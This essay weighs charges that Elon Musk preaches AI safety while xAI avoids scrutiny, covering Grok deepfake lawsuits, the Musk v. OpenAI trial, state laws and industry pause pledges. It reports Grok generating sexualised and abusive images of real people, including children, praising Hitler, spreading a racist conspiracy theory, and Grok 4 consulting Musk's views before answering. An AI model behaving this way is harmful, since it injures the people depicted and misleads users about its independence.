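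Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok deepfakes violated the country's privacy law, Karadeglija reported in June (*Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). The commissioner also said the company's changes did not go far enough.

Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies under their consumer protection laws on 23 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, calls these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX. Blair and Lewis (2026), in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*, report that Virginia wants up to $2,500 per violation. The total would depend heavily on how a court counts violations. xAI has challenged a Minnesota law on AI nude images in court.

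### Private lawsuits

Al-Khatahtbeh filed her suit on 18 November, when others were already under way. In California, a group of women are bringing a proposed class action over sexual deepfakes of them. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that xAI cannot make the women reveal their names, as the judge found their fear of retaliation reasonable. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the court later refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. Neither ruling decides whether xAI is liable.

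Some of the other claims are graver. *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images* (Mullick, 2026) reports that a Wyoming woman has joined a lawsuit alleging that Grok generated thousands of abusive images from a photograph of her as a child. Another proposed class action alleges that xAI trains Grok on its own abusive outputs, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that were proved, xAI could no longer blame only users.

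Musk has denied being aware of "any naked underage images" made by Grok, according to *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026). His wording does not rule out pictures of children in underwear, which CCDH counted. But xAI has since alleged in court that a South Carolina man used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. The lawsuit, filed in July, is the first of its kind, according to *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). xAI says the user is responsible, while the people suing xAI say the company is. In the papers for its stock market listing, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

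## Do the charges of hypocrisy against Musk hold up?

For as long as xAI has existed, people have accused Musk of warning about AI while building it. A few days after the Bletchley summit, GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) said he "has long played it both ways", talking about risks to civilisation while investing in the technology himself. Its criticism rests partly on the summit, since it covers his interview with Sunak and notes that xAI released Grok to a group of testers that same weekend.

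Later critics have mostly used material other than Bletchley. Neowin's *The hypocrisy of Elon Musk and his vision of an AI doomsday*, an editorial by a disappointed admirer, doesn't mention the summit. It contrasts Musk's warnings that AI could become an "immortal dictator" or cause a third world war with a release of Grok that lacked the limits needed to stop people making, for example, realistic violent images. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyer said in court that AI could kill everyone. The judge replied, without mentioning Bletchley, that it was "ironic" that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite these risks, according to TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die*.

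In its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute concluded more broadly that leaders' "reassuring public messaging" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverges from how the companies do business and what they want from legislators. The criticism is therefore not specific to Musk. "Reassuring" also describes him less well than the others, since he told reporters at Bletchley that AI might be the most pressing threat to humanity.

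These critics are making different accusations. Neowin's editorial accuses Musk of insincerity, questioning whether he believes his own warnings. GZERO accuses him of inconsistency, of acting against warnings he may well believe. When Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of Grok 4's safety irresponsible, he was criticising the company's performance, and his criticism would be just as valid if Musk had never mentioned AI risk. The distinction matters because a careless company can have a sincere founder, so Grok's failures, however many, don't show what Musk believes.

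### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk's motives were examined most closely in a lawsuit heard in Oakland. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission. OpenAI said he was trying to weaken a competitor.

Musk had already compared the two companies' safety under oath, in a deposition recorded in September 2025 and made public the following February. Asked about the 2023 pause letter, he said, "Nobody has committed suicide because of Grok", and added that people apparently had because of ChatGPT (PoweredbyAI's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying 'nobody committed suicide because of Grok'* (2026)). He was referring to lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The Hans India's *Musk Accuses OpenAI of Safety Lapses, Says Grok Has 'Cleaner Track Record'*.

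Those lawsuits are serious, but the comparison is weak. ChatGPT has far more users than Grok, so it would probably feature in more such cases even if the two were equally safe. A fair comparison would use the rate per user, which Musk did not give. He also chose the one kind of harm on which Grok looked better. Grok praised Hitler two months before Musk testified, and had produced millions of sexualised images by the time the public heard his testimony.

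Musk was the first witness when the trial opened in April 2026. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. The argument was awkward for the founder of a for-profit AI company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, got Musk to agree that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and Musk answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI suffered from it.

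That answer is candid, and it hurts him less than it might seem to. Musk told the jury several times that he objected only to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit company, not to for-profit AI companies in general, which is a coherent complaint about a broken promise. But it leaves him without much of a safety argument, because xAI has been a for-profit company from the start and so has the same problem he accused OpenAI of acquiring.

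Savitt's theory was that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge. Altman testified in support of it, saying that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, to control it, and even to have that control pass to his children when he died, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In 2017 the founders did discuss a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would have held a majority stake and appointed four of twelve directors, while Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would have appointed one each. Musk said his stake would have shrunk quickly as investors joined.

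Even if Altman was right about all of it, that would not show that Musk's fear of AI was fake. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone, and who trusts his own judgment more than anyone else's, has a strong reason to want control. The evidence from 2017 is a better guide to how much Musk trusts other people than to whether he believes in the danger.

The jury heard little about Grok. Musk's lawyers tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). But Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that the safety details of particular products would stay out, and that limited questions would be allowed only because Musk himself had raised profit motives. Savitt asked whether racist or sexist training material could harm an AI system. Musk replied that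 reading something racist doesn't necessarily make the reader racist.

Savitt also asked Musk about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card. Musk smiled and asked, "Why would it be a card?" Some confusion is forgivable, because the lawyer's term was loose and xAI calls its own documents model cards, but Musk did not seem to recognise the idea at all.

The case ended on 18 May without a ruling on any of this. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that they did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its founding structure. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jurors also did not decide OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, which concerned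 Musk's attempts to hire its staff for a rival business. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that Musk was a hypocrite or that OpenAI kept its promises. Musk said he would appeal and accused the judge of handing out "a free license to loot charities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk's side called only one expert at the OpenAI trial, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, to explain why AI is dangerous, according to *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*. Russell was also one of the seven reviewers for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, in which xAI got an F, though his own mark for xAI is confidential.

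### Laws that Musk supported and laws that xAI fought

During the trial, Savitt asked Musk whether he had ever posted on X about AI regulation. Musk did not know offhand, according to The Verge's *Musk's broader AI safety commitment, or lack thereof, comes up*. He had, and the post is the best evidence in his favour.

In August 2024, California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most expensive AI models. It would have made developers write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI opposed it. Musk wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

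Musk's support for the bill suggests that his warnings were more than a pose. Its annual audit went further than the referee he had requested at Bletchley. A cynic could say that he wanted to slow his rivals down, but the bill would have applied to xAI's large models too, and a young company with few safety staff would have found compliance harder than OpenAI or Google would.

xAI has since gone to court against several state laws. It has challenged Minnesota's law on AI nude images. At the trial Savitt brought up a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which Musk and xAI have also been fighting, according to The Verge's *Mechahitler might be a bad look for the AI safety defender*. And in December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and compel speech.

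Someone can support SB 1047 and oppose all three of these laws without contradiction. Musk told Sunak that government should step in where AI endangers the public, and he had superintelligence in mind, not hiring software. A company can also think a law has a good aim but is unconstitutional. The Colorado case therefore adds little to the charge of inconsistency.

The other two are harder to excuse. Minnesota's law deals with a harm that Grok has caused on an enormous scale. California's law requires companies to disclose a summary of their training data. This is less than the "insight" Musk wanted, since such a summary reveals little about what a model can do, yet xAI sued to avoid providing it. Trade secrets are a real concern, but they would be a concern for every company that Musk's referee inspected.

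SpaceX, xAI's parent, has now agreed, along with five other companies, to set up an internal safety team and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments.

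This agreement could bring xAI closer to what Musk asked for than anything it has done so far, but it might also achieve very little. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, and an auditor chosen and paid by a company may not be free to warn the public about it. The deadline has not arrived, so SpaceX deserves credit only for agreeing so far.

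### The September 2026 call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that the industry had to slow the rate at which it improves its models. According to Murphy (2026), in *Altman, Musk Back Anthropic's Call to Slow AI Development*, his concern had grown because AI that improves itself might outrun the companies' ability to control it. Altman agreed on X. As Brewster (2026) notes in *'Dario is right'*, Musk's endorsement consisted only of the three words in that title.

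Musk did not say that xAI would slow down, and there is no public sign that it has. Nine days later it released the larger Grok 4.7. The gap between Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 was 40 days, compared with 35 days between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, so the schedule barely changed. A model nine days from release must have been nearly finished, so it would be unfair to treat this one launch as a betrayal. But xAI has not announced a delay to any later model, a limit on training, or conditions under which it would accept either.

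Musk has twice supported slowing down AI in general while continuing to build it. The first time was in March 2023, when he signed the letter calling for a pause as he was setting up xAI. The article on his expert witness lists this among the case's "contradictions".

Musk could sincerely want a rule that binds every AI company and still decline to follow it alone, because a company that slows down by itself loses ground to competitors and may do nothing for safety. Governments treat arms control the same way. According to the Future of Life Institute, his rivals Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause earlier in 2026, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Neither offered to go first. By that standard, Musk's failure to slow xAI is ordinary, though he has said much less than they have about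 what terms he would accept.

The explanation does not account for xAI's lack of openness. xAI could publish its risk thresholds, name its outside testers or answer a survey about its safety team without losing much ground in the race. If Musk wants every company to do these things, he doesn't need to wait for the others. The charge of inconsistency is therefore much stronger on outside scrutiny than on speed.

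Five days after endorsing Amodei's essay, Musk was absent when King Charles hosted AI companies at Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss common principles for developing the technology. Koopman (2026), in *Musk skips King's AI safety summit with world's biggest tech chiefs*, contrasts his absence with his support for greater oversight. But his absence is weak evidence of whether he would accept a regulator, because the event was a one-day discussion with no power to bind anyone. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were due to attend in person, but Koopman expected OpenAI to send its chief financial officer instead of Altman, and reported only that Anthropic had sent senior representatives.

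### The defences

Musk promised nothing at Bletchley, so he did not break his word there. The charge of hypocrisy could still hold, because someone who says every restaurant should let inspectors in and then keeps them out of his own is a hypocrite even if he promised nothing. xAI did make promises six months later in Seoul, and it was late with the updated framework it had said it would publish.

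A second defence is that if somebody is going to build superhuman AI anyway, developers who take the danger seriously may do more good by building it too than by staying out. Musk helped found OpenAI partly for this reason, as a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic has justified its own existence in a similar way. Because it can be rational to build something one fears, the judge's remark about irony is not decisive by itself.

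But this argument holds only if the worried developer is more careful than the companies it competes with. Otherwise it has only added another competitor. xAI published nothing about its dangerous-capability tests when it launched Grok 4, and the Index's reviewers placed it behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI may improve, and a company with a frontier model has influence that an outsider lacks. For now, though, its record undermines the best reason Musk could give for founding it.

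Musk's supporters can also point to his theory that a curious, truth-seeking AI would be good for humanity. On that view, answering questions that other chatbots refuse is part of what makes Grok safe, and critics who count refusals are measuring the wrong thing. This explains how Musk could release a rude chatbot and fear superintelligence in the same week without being insincere, since his idea of safety differs from his critics'.

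The theory should be judged by whether Grok is truthful, and the evidence is mixed. Grok 4.6 was rarely dishonest under pressure in xAI's own tests. But Grok has also spread a racist conspiracy theory, and Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, which is not truth-seeking in any useful sense. Even if curiosity did make an AI safe, outsiders would still have to test the model to know how curious or honest it was, so they would still need the insight Musk asked for.

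Then there is the objection that Grok's scandals, however ugly, have nothing to do with human extinction. As a matter of category this is correct. Nobody should infer from the sexualised images that Musk was lying about superintelligence, and commentators who do so are confusing performance with sincerity. (The objection is no comfort at all to the people in the images.)

The scandals still bear on how xAI would handle something worse. In July 2025, xAI's staff took hours to notice a bad code change, and a similar lapse could matter far more in a more capable model. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave a political reason in 2023 for addressing immediate harms and loss of control together. In remarks quoted by GZERO Media, he said that people who fear losing control of AI have to support those who warn about immediate harms, so that the two groups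 become allies in getting safety standards started. Musk's company has instead gone to court over a law on AI nude images.

The last defence is that xAI's rivals have also behaved badly, which is true. The Index's reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of a "moving goalpost" on their pledges to pause, in some cases because the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Much of the industry has failed to live up to its warnings, so it would be wrong to single Musk out for this. Some of his critics also work for companies that gain from his embarrassment.

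None of that makes xAI's testing any better or rebuts the charge that Musk asks for scrutiny his own company avoids. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pledges, but unlike xAI, they answered the institute's questions about their safety work.
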